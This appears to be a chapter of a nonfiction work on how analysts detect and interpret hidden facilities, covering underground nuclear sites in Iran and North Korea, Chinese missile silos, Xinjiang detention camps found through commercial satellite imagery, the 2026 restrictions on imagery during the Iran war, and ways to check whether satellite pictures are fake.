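Iraq kept its magnets in ordinary buildings, but other states have put their most valuable equipment inside mountains, where no camera can see it and few bombs can reach it. A state can hide an underground site's existence, its purpose, or its contents at a given moment, and uncovering each takes different evidence.

### What comes out of the mountain

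The most obvious trace of a tunnel is the rock that came out of it, which engineers call spoil. Take a hall 150 meters long, 20 meters wide and 10 meters high, with room for a couple of thousand centrifuges. Its volume is 30,000 cubic meters. A kilometer of access tunnel, 6 meters wide and 6 meters high, adds another 36,000, more than the hall itself. Blasting breaks the rock into pieces with gaps between them, so granite swells to roughly 1.6 times its original volume. The total is

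(30,000 + 36,000) × 1.6 = 105,600 cubic meters

Removing the spoil would take 8,800 truckloads of 12 cubic meters each, or 29 a day for 300 working days. Piled five meters deep, it would cover about three soccer fields.

An analyst who measures such a heap from above can only roughly estimate the size of the cavity. The swelling factor can range from 1.4 to 1.8, depending on the rock and how tightly the trucks packed it, so this heap could have come from a cavity of 59,000 to 75,000 cubic meters. The crew can also shrink the heap by tipping some of the rock into a valley or building roads with it.

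Analysts cannot work out a tunnel's layout from the spoil heap either. In *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, a study of an Iranian site for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, Bermudez (2026) points out that tunnels dug level, upward or downward all produce about the same amount of spoil. Analysts can estimate a hall's depth from the height of the mountain above its entrance, but only by assuming that the tunnel runs level. If it drops 5 meters in every 100, a hall half a kilometer in is 25 meters deeper than they estimated.

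Entrances are harder to disguise than spoil because vehicles must keep using them. Each entrance needs a road, a level area where trucks can turn, and usually a concrete frame to hold back loose rock. Builders can bury the power line, as Iraq did at Tarmiya, but the site also needs ventilation openings for the people and machines underground.

Nearly all the heat leaves through those openings too, because rock conducts it very slowly. The time heat takes to spread through a layer of rock is roughly

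time ≈ thickness² ÷ thermal diffusivity

Granite has a thermal diffusivity of about one millionth of a square meter per second, so heat would take about 200 years to reach the surface from a hall 80 meters down, compared with about six weeks from a pipe two meters down. A thermal camera pointed at the mountainside above a deep hall therefore records nothing useful, and analysts have to look for warm air at a vent or warm water at a drain. Even the vent may be only slightly warm, because a couple of thousand early centrifuges probably give off well under a megawatt, far less than an underground data center would.

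### Instruments that look through rock

A cavity contains less mass than solid rock, so gravity just above it is slightly weaker. For a compact cavity the difference is about G × density × volume ÷ distance², where G is the gravitational constant. For the 30,000-cubic-meter hall under 80 meters of granite, it is about nine parts in 100 million of normal gravity. A good portable gravimeter can detect smaller differences, but surveyors would first have to subtract the effects of slopes and natural changes in the rock, which are often larger than the effect of the cavity. They would also have to walk over the mountain, because the method works only within a few hundred meters. At a satellite's altitude of 250 kilometers, the signal is ten million times weaker.

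Seismometers can pick up blasting from farther away. An explosion's magnitude falls by roughly 0.75 for each tenfold reduction in explosive, so a tunneling crew that sets off 200 kilograms at once would produce a magnitude of about 1.2, compared with 2.5 for 10 tons. The smaller blast would have been about 16 times too weak for the station at Nilore to detect from 750 kilometers away in May 1998. A quiet station within perhaps 100 kilometers might record it, but would also record quarry blasts from across the region. Drills, fans and trucks are much fainter, and a sensor usually has to be within a few kilometers to detect them.

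Satellite radar penetrates at most a few meters of very dry sand, and less of wet ground. A crew dragging a radar set over dry granite may find a cavity tens of meters down. Satellite radar is more useful for comparing images from different passes, which can reveal where trucks have disturbed a gravel road or where a fresh heap of spoil has settled.

A hostile state will not let a team survey the ground above its underground facility, so monitors mostly watch the surface by satellite and look for someone who has been inside.

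### Chekhov and Sharapovo

In the late 1940s the Soviet Union began digging deep bunkers from which its leaders could run the country during a nuclear war. Two were near Chekhov and Sharapovo, outside Moscow. According to Bruce, the Soviets made the visible parts look like research and development centers, and American analysts believed that they were. In Bell and Whaley's terms this was repackaging, because the sites were visible but their purpose was secret.

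The small Air Force group that worked on deception full time found out the truth in the early 1980s by comparing ten years of satellite images, looking for changes and for anything that did not belong at a research center. Bruce does not list what they found, but a long record would help reveal slow changes. If a heap of excavated rock grew by 1 percent a month, it would look the same in two consecutive monthly pictures but would be 3.3 times as large after ten years. That growth would be suspicious because a laboratory has no reason to keep producing rock after construction ends.

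The Reagan White House took the bunkers as a sign that Soviet leaders were preparing to fight a long nuclear war. But a government that only feared such a war would build bunkers too, so knowing what the sites were for did not show what Soviet leaders intended.

### Kumchang-ri

In August 1998 The New York Times reported that American intelligence agencies had found a huge underground project at Kumchang-ri, about 40 kilometers from North Korea's nuclear center at Yongbyon. North Korea had agreed in 1994 to freeze its production of plutonium in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. Some American analysts suspected that the site would hold a secret reactor or a plant for extracting plutonium, either of which would have wrecked the agreement.

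North Korea denied it and asked for $300 million to let Americans look. The United States refused to pay for access, but it promised about 600,000 tons of food aid around March 1999, when the two governments agreed on a visit. American officials denied that the food was payment.

A team from the United States spent several days at the site that May and found an unfinished, empty network of tunnels. The State Department reported that the tunnels were unsuitable for a plutonium reactor and poorly designed for an extraction plant, although North Korea could adapt them with substantial work. A second visit a year later turned up nothing to change that view.

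North Korea had nine months between the newspaper report and the visit to remove equipment, so the empty tunnels proved little. The shape of the tunnels was better evidence because it would have been hard to change in that time. But the inspectors could rule out only the purposes they had come to check, and their findings did not show what North Korea wanted the tunnels for.

The United States spent months on diplomacy because of the false alarm and, on a skeptical view, gave away a great deal of food, though to a country with a famine. The alarm also kept attention on plutonium at about the time North Korea was acquiring centrifuge technology from Pakistan. A centrifuge plant fits in a far less conspicuous building than a reactor.

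### How Fordow came to light

Iran built its Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain near the city of Qom. Time reported in 2009 that Western agencies had noticed suspicious activity there in 2006, and that an anti-aircraft battery newly moved to the mountain suggested the site was important. American officials later explained that tunnels like these could have had several uses at an early stage.

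On 21 September 2009 Iran told the IAEA that it was building a second enrichment plant, without saying where. American officials believed Iran had learned that the plant was no longer secret. Four days later President Obama and the leaders of Britain and France announced the location.

The American government said only that it had relied on several kinds of intelligence. That November, the IAEA reported that several governments had given it detailed information about the plant's design, which matched what inspectors saw in October. A satellite cannot photograph a hall inside a mountain, so the information probably came from a person, a document or an intercepted message.

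Satellite images did help date the work at the site. Iran told the agency that it had decided in the second half of 2007 to build the plant, but older commercial images showed construction there between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. The digging could have begun for another purpose, as Iran maintained, but inspectors now had grounds to question its account.

Fordow's size was evidence too. Iran planned about 3,000 centrifuges there, which could have produced only a few percent of the enriched uranium a large power reactor needs each year. But they could have made enough material for at least one bomb a year if supplied with partly enriched uranium from Iran's main plant at Natanz.

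### Trucks at the entrances in June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in on 22 June with strikes on Fordow, Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. Satellites had photographed unusual traffic at the tunnels in the days before the American attack. The War Zone's *Iran’s Fordow Nuclear Site Likely Sealed Up Before B-2 Strikes* quotes the satellite company Maxar, which saw 16 cargo trucks on Fordow's access road on 19 June. By the next day most had moved about a kilometer away, and several bulldozers were near the entrance. The Financial Express' *Iran likely filled tunnels at nuclear sites ahead of US strikes* describes images of trucks dumping soil into the tunnels at Isfahan on 20 June.

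Some officials and analysts suspected that Iran had used the trucks to remove its most valuable uranium. But trucks can also bring soil to fill a tunnel, which protects whatever is left inside from blast and intruders. Both kinds of truck can appear at the same entrance on the same day, and analysts may not be able to tell them apart in a photograph from above. The trucks were good evidence that Iran expected an attack, but they didn't reliably show what it had done with the uranium.

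### Damage inside a mountain

American bombers dropped twelve of their largest bombs on Fordow. Each weighs 30,000 pounds and can reportedly go through 60 meters of ground before exploding, but Fordow's halls were reportedly at least 80 meters down, so the planners aimed at the ventilation. Bermudez describes six craters above a shaft leading to the centrifuge hall, and a method in which one bomb opens a hole and another enters through it.

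President Trump said the strikes had obliterated the sites. A preliminary assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency, leaked on 24 June, reportedly judged that the strikes had set Iran's nuclear program back by only months. The White House called the assessment "flat-out wrong", according to the New Statesman (2025).

Nobody outside Iran, and perhaps nobody inside it, could inspect the halls. The Dispatch's *The Hidden Cost of Intelligence Leaks* explains why this lack of access weakened every other source. Satellites show little of the damage underground, collapsed entrances keep informants out, and intercepted conversations are of limited use when the speakers do not know the extent of the damage themselves.

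The best public evidence came from engineering. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said on 26 June that Fordow's centrifuges were "no longer working" (quoted in the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, June 27, 2025* (2025)). He had not seen them, but he reasoned that centrifuges spin so fast that even small vibrations can destroy them, and the bombs had caused much stronger ones. Iran International reported that in September the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington group led by the former inspector David Albright, estimated from IAEA reports that the June attacks had knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges at three sites.

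The two sides in Washington were partly arguing about different things. If the centrifuges were wrecked, the strikes had destroyed most of Iran's ability to enrich uranium, which supports the president's view. But if its enriched uranium had survived, Iran would need far less work to make a bomb than a country starting from nothing, which supports the more cautious view.

### The missing uranium

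Just before the war, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to weapons grade and enough for about ten bombs. Iran stored it as uranium hexafluoride, a solid at room temperature. The whole stockpile would weigh about 650 kilograms in that form and take up about 130 liters, less than a bathtub holds. (Nobody would put it all in one container, because that much uranium in one place could start a chain reaction.)

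It is therefore much harder to establish what an underground site contains than that it exists. Digging out the example hall took 8,800 truckloads, but a single truck could carry all of Iran's most enriched uranium in or out.

An Airbus satellite may have photographed that truck on 9 June 2025, four days before the war. The picture shows a flatbed with 18 containers at an entrance to the Isfahan tunnels. It attracted no public attention until Le Monde reported on it in March 2026. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Iran likely transferred highly enriched uranium to Isfahan before the June strikes* (2026) calculated that the containers could have held up to 30 kilograms of uranium each, or 540 kilograms in total, which is more than the entire stockpile.

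That figure is only what the truck could have carried. Joseph Rodgers, a nuclear specialist at CSIS, said in *Where Is Iran's Highly Enriched Uranium?* (Granados and Torbati, 2026) that the load might have been other chemicals. Some analysts thought Iran might have meant the truck to be seen, as a signal or a deception, according to a summary of *Satellite Image Shows Mysterious Cargo at Iranian Nuclear Site in 2025* (Balluffier, 2026). The New Statesman reports that inspectors last saw the uranium on 10 June, a day after the photograph. If that is right, Iran is unlikely to have secretly removed the whole stockpile on 9 June, though it could have moved part of it, or all of it with the inspectors' knowledge.

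The governments involved also disagreed. According to the leaked American assessment, Iran had probably moved most of the stockpile before the strikes. A senior Israeli official told Reuters that July that the uranium "was not removed and has not been moved since", according to Iran International's *Iran did not remove 60% enriched uranium from struck nuclear sites* (2025). By March 2026 Grossi believed that much of the uranium was in the Isfahan tunnels, with a smaller share probably at Natanz. His view fits both the photograph and the Israeli official's statement if Iran took the uranium to Isfahan before the war and left it there.

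Photographing the truck took luck. Suppose a truck stops at an open tunnel for 20 minutes and one satellite passes overhead each day. If their schedules are unrelated, the chance that the satellite passes during the stop is 20 ÷ 1,440, or about 1.4 percent. Reopening a blocked tunnel is easier to catch because it takes longer. If the digging lasts three days and each daily pass has an even chance of a clear view, the chance of photographing it at least once is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 percent.

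### Digging during the 2026 war

Iran was blocking tunnels again before the next war. The Institute for Science and International Security's *New Activity at the Esfahan Nuclear Site* (2026) describes a satellite image from 29 January 2026 that shows six dump trucks full of soil on the road to two of the Isfahan tunnel entrances. The northernmost entrance seemed to be open in the image. The United States and Israel attacked at the end of February. They bombed Natanz again in March, possibly to bury uranium there. By 8 April Iran had also put barriers on the roads to the Isfahan tunnels, perhaps to slow a ground raid.

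Iran had reason to fear a raid. Crissy (2026), in *Iran seals uranium stockpiles, complicating US transfer plans*, relays a CNN report that American forces had prepared a mission to seize the uranium before Trump blocked it, and that Iran was collapsing tunnels and laying mines at the entrances. Even Iran would now need heavy machinery to get the uranium out, which made any removal easier for the United States to detect. But the collapsed tunnels also let Iran claim that it could not reach the uranium to hand it over.

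A state can quickly undo such damage, as Iran's work at its missile bases showed. American and Israeli aircraft had bombed tunnel entrances to trap mobile launchers underground. On 10 April, during a ceasefire, satellites photographed loaders and dump trucks clearing the rubble at two bases, according to a CNN report summarized in Even Keel News' *Iran clears missile tunnels during ceasefire* (2026). Bombing the entrances delayed Iran but did not destroy what was inside, and it forced Iran to dig where satellites could watch.

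### Pickaxe Mountain

Iran's most closely watched underground site is inside a granite mountain just south of Natanz that Americans call Pickaxe Mountain. Iran has been tunneling there since late 2020, and published estimates put the halls 80 to 100 meters down. Neither country's bombers had hit the site by September 2026. An older tunnel complex, built in 2007, lies inside a neighboring mountain.

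After the June 2025 strikes, two Washington groups interpreted the construction differently. CSIS thought Iran had stepped up its work. *Update on Iran’s Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, by Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, found no acceleration and described a project in its late stages, with a wall around it and building materials by the entrances. It also noted water running steadily from the eastern entrance that Iran had been slowest to finish, which suggested trouble with the rock.

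They were more worried about the older tunnels. A truck had left that area at about nine in the morning on 18 June 2025, four days before the American strikes. By 10 August, crews were covering the entrances with thick concrete slabs and soil, much as Iran had protected Fordow's ventilation shafts before the attack. Iran may have put something valuable inside, or it may only have been reacting to the attack on Fordow seven weeks earlier.

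Evidence that work had sped up became much stronger in 2026. Bermudez compared radar and optical images covering six years and found more road activity that year than at any earlier time. Iran had raised and hardened the entrances, paved the roads and flattened or removed much of the spoil, which will make the size of the tunnels harder to estimate. Work continued even after 17 June, when Iran signed a memorandum with the United States promising to keep its nuclear program as it was.

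Israeli intelligence reportedly claimed that Iran had moved centrifuges into the mountain. Bermudez could not confirm or refute this. The heavy construction gave some reason to doubt that Iran was enriching uranium there, since a working plant needs clean, stable conditions, but Iran could have stored crated centrifuges there while builders finished the hall. The IAEA asked for information and access but, according to CSIS, got no answer. By then, commercial suppliers were also withholding recent optical images of the area from outside analysts.

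On 26 November Trump said that the United States had not seen "any real activity" at Pickaxe Mountain recently. The last image in the CSIS study was from 9 August, so his statement and the study could both be true. If the site is quiet, it may have been abandoned or construction may have finished.

### A new mountain and a plant without an address

Albright's institute announced another site that same week, near Behjatabad, about 62 kilometers from both Isfahan and Pickaxe Mountain. *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* (Cook, 2026) describes how the institute reconstructed the site's history from old images. Building began in December 2025, a road appeared by January and tunnels followed in the spring. By 24 November 2026 the site had checkpoints, a wall and at least four active tunnel entrances.

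The institute said it could not rule out a nuclear purpose. Sam Lair, an analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, thought the site might be a missile base because its tunnel entrances resembled those at other Iranian bases, but said it was too early to tell. Commercial imagery revealed the digging within a year but could not show which explanation was right, because underground missile bases and centrifuge plants both need roads, guards and tunnels.

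Finding underground sites looks easier than learning their purpose or contents, partly because nobody can list the sites that monitors never found, a problem Amrom Katz raised about hidden Soviet weapons. Among the known sites, establishing the purpose took about three years at Fordow and far longer near Chekhov, but the purpose usually stayed the same afterward. The contents can change with the next truck, so tracking them requires inspectors who can return, or seals and cameras they can leave behind.

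Monitors may know little about a site even after a state has admitted that it exists and what it is for. Iran declared its third enrichment plant, at Isfahan, to the IAEA on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that morning. Many diplomats believe the plant is in the tunnels. In November 2026, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was, what condition it was in, or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

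## Commercial satellites and open-source analysts, 2000 to 2026

Most of what the public knows about Pickaxe Mountain and the site near Behjatabad comes from commercial satellite images. When India prepared its 1998 nuclear tests, hardly anyone outside a few governments could get a satellite image sharp enough to show a truck. Commercial satellites have since given rise to open-source analysts, who work outside government using commercial imagery and other public data.

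### From one meter to 25 centimeters

Commercial satellite images were useful even when they were coarse. ABC News used images from the French SPOT satellites to confirm the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, according to Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China's missile program*. SPOT's smallest pixels were 10 meters across. Ikonos, the first commercial satellite with one-meter resolution, was launched in September 1999 and could photograph a site about every three days if a customer ordered it.

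Sharper images were slow to become affordable. Korda (2026) writes in *Eyes in the Sky* that in 2010 the best resolution most providers offered at a reasonable price was still close to one meter, enough to spot an aircraft on a runway but not to identify its type. Several providers now sell images at 25 centimeters or better. A standing person covers about two pixels at that resolution, so an analyst can count people but not recognize them.

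The larger change was that satellites began taking pictures more often. Planet now uses more than 200 satellites to provide daily coverage at a resolution of about 3 meters. Korda says some fleets can image the whole globe daily at 50 centimeters. This probably means that the satellites could point at any place on a given day, not that they record the whole globe, because covering the same ground at 50 centimeters takes 36 times as many pixels as at 3 meters.

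Companies also sell radar images, and analysts compare passes over the same place with a method called coherent change detection. Each radar pixel records the strength of the echo and its phase, meaning the point in the wave's cycle at which it returned. If s₁ and s₂ are the values of one pixel on the two dates, written as complex numbers, the match over a small patch of ground is

coherence = |Σ s₁s₂*| ÷ √(Σ|s₁|² × Σ|s₂|²)

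where s₂* is s₂ with its phase reversed. The result is close to 1 if nothing has moved and close to 0 if the surface has been churned up. With 3-centimeter waves, a stone that moves 7.5 millimeters toward the satellite shortens the round trip by half a wavelength, which flips the phase of its echo. Passing trucks lower the coherence of a gravel road in this way, but so do wind and rain.

Outsiders have had less access to thermal images. The American Landsat satellites, whose images are free, record heat in blocks about 100 meters across. The British company SatVu launched a satellite in June 2023 that could resolve details 3.5 meters across, but it failed that December.

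### How long a site goes unseen

On the last day before India's first 1998 test, the five known American satellites made 14 passes over Pokhran, and the longest gap between them was 5 hours and 39 minutes. For n passes at random times of day, the longest gap should average

(24 ÷ n) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) hours

With 14 passes, that comes to 5.6 hours, very close to the real figure. Cutting the longest gap to one hour would take about 130 passes a day, or 65 satellites that each see the site twice.

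| Coverage | Smallest detail | Longest time unseen |
|---|---|---|
| American satellites over Pokhran, 10–11 May 1998 | Secret | 5 hours 39 minutes |
| Ikonos, 2000, if a customer ordered every picture | 1 meter | About 3 days |
| Planet's daily archive, 2026 | 3 meters | About a day, longer under cloud |
| 65 high-resolution satellites, if a customer ordered every pass | Under 1 meter | About an hour |

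Commercial fleets are now large enough to make the last row possible, at least for someone who could buy from every company at once. But high-resolution satellites mostly photograph what customers ask for, so a site that no one suspects may go months without a detailed picture. Planet's smaller satellites photograph it anyway, and an analyst can go back to those pictures later.

Commercial satellite images reveal a hidden site only if someone examines them. Crews began building missile silos near Yumen, in western China, in March 2020. Planet's satellites photographed the area almost daily, but no outside analyst noticed the construction until June 2021, 15 months after it began.

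### Silos under domes

The search that led to Yumen began with a short film of a military exercise on Chinese state television. Hans Kristensen, of the Federation of American Scientists, used satellite photographs to trace the exercise to a missile training area near Jilantai, where crews were building new kinds of silo. They had put garage-like roofs over the first four and, in early 2021, inflatable domes over ten more.

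Decker Eveleth, then finishing college, found the same domes in Planet's pictures of the desert near Yumen. *Chinese ICBM Silos* (Lewis and Eveleth, 2021) counted 120 construction sites across about 700 square miles, each roughly 3 kilometers from the next. Trenches, presumably for cables, linked groups of ten sites to what may have been launch control centers.

The covers made the silos easier to find. A typical dome covered 4,125 square meters, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction*, so it filled about 460 of Planet's 3-meter pixels. An open pit 15 meters across, like one photographed at Jilantai before it was roofed, would have filled about 20. Higher-resolution satellites could have shown the pits, but each of their images covered only about 30 square miles. Searching all of Gansu, the province that contains Yumen, would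 have taken about 5,500 images.

Once analysts knew what to look for, they found two more silo fields within weeks. Korda and Kristensen announced a second field near Hami on 26 July 2021, with an estimated 110 silos. Domes covered at least 14 of them, so most of the estimate rested on the site's layout. On 12 August a US Air Force research institute disclosed a third field in Inner Mongolia, where the Arms Control Association's *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered* reports at least 29 silos under construction. Korda now puts the total for the three fields at 320.

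The domes could have covered something else, and the Chinese government neither confirmed nor denied that they hid silos. A Capella Space radar satellite imaged one dome through its fabric that July, showing activity at the center but little detail. Better evidence came by late 2021, when crews had removed more than 40 domes, revealing hatches, small outbuildings and access roads with turns wide enough for missile trucks. The Federation's analysts also checked a site with similar spacing elsewhere in China and found it was a wind farm.

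Lewis and Eveleth first said that work at Yumen had begun after February 2021, but soon corrected this when they found earlier construction in older pictures. Lewis suspected a shell game, in which China would move a few missiles among many silos so that an attacker could not tell which to hit. The United States had once planned 4,600 shelters for 200 missiles on the same principle. Asia Times reported in June 2026 that China had about 100 missiles in its main silo fields, fewer than one for every three silos. That is consistent with a shell game, but China may also still be installing missiles.

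### Blank tiles on a Chinese map

Reports of mass detention of Uighurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang emerged in 2017, but journalists there could seldom get near the camps. An investigation of the camps began in 2018, when a team that included Alison Killing, an architect, and Megha Rajagopalan, a BuzzFeed News reporter, noticed gray squares covering a known camp on Baidu Maps, a Chinese service similar to Google Maps. The squares appeared at one zoom level. *Blanked-Out Spots on Baidu Maps* (2020) quotes a description by the team of how the squares vanished when it zoomed in further, leaving only the ordinary street map.

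The reporters checked other known camps and found the same gray squares. They then mapped all of the roughly five million masked squares in Xinjiang. According to The Week's *China blanks out map to hide vast network of Uighur detention camps*, the squares also covered military bases, power plants, mines and some factories. The team concentrated on places near towns and major roads, since a large camp needs staff and supplies. They examined uncensored pictures of these places from Google Earth and satellite companies.

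That left some 50,000 locations, which the reporters sorted through with purpose-built software. They used the gray squares to decide where to look, then searched for walls and watchtowers. The Map Room's *Blank Map Tiles Point to Locations of Xinjiang Detention Centres* reports that they ended up with 428 locations that had the features of prisons or detention centers, about one in 117.

BuzzFeed News' *China Secretly Built A Vast New Infrastructure To Imprison Muslims* combined the images with dozens of interviews with former detainees. Other sources had confirmed 92 of the 268 compounds built since 2017. The other 176 were identified from imagery alone, so mistakes are most likely among them. *Netizens, local residents disprove satellite imagery-based accusations on Xinjiang*, published by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, claimed that one supposed camp in Shule county was a housing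 estate. Killing disputed this on Twitter. Even if the newspaper was right about Shule, one error would not undermine a list with 92 independently confirmed sites.

### When hiding gives a site away

Concealment helps analysts identify secret sites only if those sites use it more often than innocent ones do. An inflatable dome in the suburbs of Beijing probably covers a tennis court, but a hundred domes spaced 3 kilometers apart in a desert have almost no innocent explanation. The gray squares on Baidu's maps were a much weaker sign of a secret site, because the censors also hid power plants and mines.

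An owner can make covers less revealing by also covering harmless places. This takes almost no effort on a digital map, and the reporters would have learned nothing from the masking if a censor had masked all of Xinjiang. Covering real construction sites is expensive. Shelters may also be useful even if they attract attention. The Chinese domes kept out sandstorms, let crews pour concrete in winters that reached minus 25 degrees Celsius, and hid how the silos were built. The Chinese government may have cared more about protecting those details than about hiding the silo fields.

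### Fences removed and lights dimmed

In Xinjiang, some features that analysts had used to identify camps later disappeared. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a research group partly funded by the Australian government, mapped 380 suspected detention facilities in 2020. DW reported that at least 70 had lost internal fences or perimeter walls, and that eight of those showed signs of closing. Radio Free Asia's *Study Finds 380 Camps in Xinjiang's Still Expanding Internment Program* reports that the Chinese government had taken selected journalists on tours of low-security camps like these.

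Taking down a fence may mean that guards have relaxed control, or only that the owner wants visitors and satellite analysts to think so. Evidence from the rest of the detention system helped analysts interpret such changes. Chinese officials said that detainees had "graduated", but ASPI found at least 60 facilities with new construction around or after that time, half of them higher-security sites. The Strategist's *Uncovering China's Muslim gulag*, ASPI's own account, describes a new camp in Kashgar with a 14-metre wall.

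RAND, an American research institute, measured how much light each facility gave off at night, a sign that owners might not think to fake. RAND's *China's Disappeared Uyghurs* reports that 51 sites had dimmed enough to suggest they had closed. Daytime photographs showed cars in the parking lots, people outside or paths cleared of snow at most of the 51. The researchers concluded that only 11 looked closed, so an analyst relying on the lights alone would have been wrong about roughly four sites in five.

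### The imagery blackout of 2026

A watched state can also pressure the companies that sell satellite images, as the United States did in 2026 when satellites were photographing its bases.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. In the first days, journalists used satellite images to report damage to American bases and to investigate a missile strike that killed about 175 people at a girls' school in Minab, Iran. The images showed that a precision weapon had hit the school, and videos suggested that the weapon was an American Tomahawk missile. President Trump denied responsibility, but news organizations later reported that a US military investigation had also concluded that the missile was American, according to GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists' Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026).

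Planet then cut off new pictures in stages, which CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026), from the Columbia Journalism Review, sets out in detail.

| Date in 2026 | What Planet did |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Delayed new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones by four days |
| 11 March | Extended the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran and nearby allied bases |
| 4 April | Withheld everything taken since about 8 March indefinitely, with case-by-case exceptions |
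| By early July | Began restoring access |

Planet told customers in April that the US government had asked all imagery providers to withhold pictures voluntarily. Vantor, formerly Maxar, also restricted who could buy images of places where American and allied forces were operating. It told Reuters that the government had not contacted it and that it was applying its own long-standing policy (Shakil 2026, *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*). The Washington Post, however, wrote that Vantor had complied with a government request. Even without a formal request, Vantor would have known what the government, its biggest customer, wanted.

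Since 1992, American satellite operators have needed a federal license that lets officials order them to withhold images for national security. This power is known as shutter control, and officials have never formally invoked it. In October 2001 the Pentagon instead bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph Afghanistan at high resolution. Under rules revised in 2020, a formal order must cover the smallest area for the shortest time necessary, but this limit does not apply when officials ask operators to withhold images voluntarily.

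Planet said it wanted to keep Iran from using its pictures to attack American and allied personnel. A short delay helps protect aircraft, which may move within hours, but does little for a barracks, which stays in place and already appears in years of older pictures. Sam Lair, an analyst at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, thought a two-week delay was enough to solve the targeting problem and suspected that embarrassment explained the indefinite hold. The government could reply that fresh pictures of damage help an attacker decide what to hit again. But CJR found no evidence that Iran had used images from any American company, and Iran had other suppliers.

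The restrictions also outlasted the heaviest fighting. In October, the American image reseller Apollo Mapping told customers in its *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options* that the restricted zones had shrunk significantly after six difficult months. The zones had included some places in Europe and North America. According to a November New York Times opinion article relayed in Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026), the limits had also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon, and Planet had only partially restored access.

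### MizarVision

MizarVision, a Chinese company founded in Hangzhou in 2021, had already shown before the war that a request to American firms could achieve little. It owns no satellites, but buys images and uses AI to find and label the military equipment in them. Asia Times reports that on 26 February, two days before the war, it posted pictures that identified F-22 fighters at Ovda Air Base in Israel, American radar planes at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia, and the positions of aircraft carriers. By 1 March it had added bases in Jordan, Kuwait, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, according to NDTV's *China's Eyes In Space Exposed US War Machine*.

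MizarVision does not disclose where its pictures come from. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence 'exposing' U.S. forces*, a reprinted Washington Post report, found that some seemed to come from Vantor and the European company Airbus. Vantor said it did not sell to Chinese customers, and Planet said it had checked and the wartime images were not its own. One American specialist believed that MizarVision bought many of its pictures from Jilin, a Chinese commercial fleet that American shutter control does not cover.

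Iran later struck Prince Sultan repeatedly and destroyed an E-3 radar plane there, but this doesn't show that MizarVision's posts guided the attack. Satellite images suggest that crews had repeatedly parked the E-3 in the same spot on an open taxiway, so any recent picture would have been enough. Khomenko's *China's AI Satellites Are Helping Iran Hunt US Bases, Intelligence Warns* cites an ABC News report that the US Defense Intelligence Agency believed Iran was using the company's data. But the Post reported that Russia was giving Iran targeting information.

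When the United States imposed sanctions on 8 May, it described MizarVision's role more cautiously. The U.S. State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2026) accused MizarVision of publishing images of American military activity. It accused a second Chinese company, The Earth Eye, of providing images to Iran, and a third, Chang Guang, of photographing American and allied bases in response to Iranian requests. If the last charge is true, Iran could request images instead of relying on those MizarVision published.

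MizarVision may have exaggerated its abilities. It claimed to have tracked the American buildup "months in advance" of the operation to capture Venezuela's president, yet the operation reportedly surprised the Chinese government. Finding aircraft on a runway is also easier than working out what their commanders intend.

Even so, the American government had lost most of its control over who could see its bases. Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that when American companies stopped supplying images, competitors, including Chinese ones, quickly offered pictures of the same places. The restrictions mainly hurt journalists and aid groups that had relied on American companies. Iran could still get pictures, so American forces, like other watched forces, had to spread their aircraft across isolated taxiways. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said of foreign help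 to Iran that "ultimately we move things around".

### Faked pictures and how to test them

With fewer trusted images available, a fake is harder to disprove. The Israeli news site ynet reported in June 2026 that AI-altered satellite pictures had become part of the deception in the Iran war. Researchers at the University of Washington had shown the method five years earlier. They trained software on satellite images of Seattle and Beijing, then used it to turn a map of part of Tacoma into fake satellite images in the style of either city. The fakes kept Tacoma's road layout but showed buildings that had never existed. The researchers could often detect them from their color and sharpness, though newer software may not leave the same flaws.

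A safer test is to compare the suspicious picture with one from another satellite. In 2014 the Russian defense ministry published satellite images to support its claim that Ukraine had shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17. Bellingcat, an open-source research group, compared them with commercial images and found that vegetation and other details did not match the dates Russia had given. It also ran the pictures through a program that looks for uneven compression, and claimed that the results proved tampering. Image specialists, including the program's developer, rejected the compression analysis, but the comparison of the landscapes was much stronger evidence.

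During the blackout, Washington Post reporters used the same kind of comparison to check pictures of damaged American bases that Iranian state-affiliated media had published. The Philadelphia Inquirer carried their investigation as *Iran has hit far more U.S. military assets than reported* (2026). The reporters located 128 of the images and compared them with free pictures from the European Sentinel-2 satellites and, where they could, with Planet's. They authenticated 109, could not settle the other 19, and found none that had been manipulated. Including ten more damaged structures they found in Planet's pictures, they counted 228 damaged or destroyed structures and pieces of equipment at 15 sites, far more than the US government had acknowledged.

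The comparison could not rule out small alterations. Sentinel-2's sharpest pixels are 10 meters across, so a burned barracks 60 meters long and 15 meters wide covers about nine of them, while a 7-meter truck covers less than one. The reporters therefore counted only one damaged structure wherever they lacked a sharp independent image, even if the Iranian image seemed to show several. Planet's images would have settled many of these cases, but the company was withholding almost all those taken after 8 March.

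Genuine images can also mislead, because Iran chose which ones to release and had no reason to publish its misses. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel who reviewed the images for the Post, suggested that American commanders might have made empty parts of their bases look occupied. If so, some of the damage Iran publicized was to buildings the Americans had wanted it to hit.

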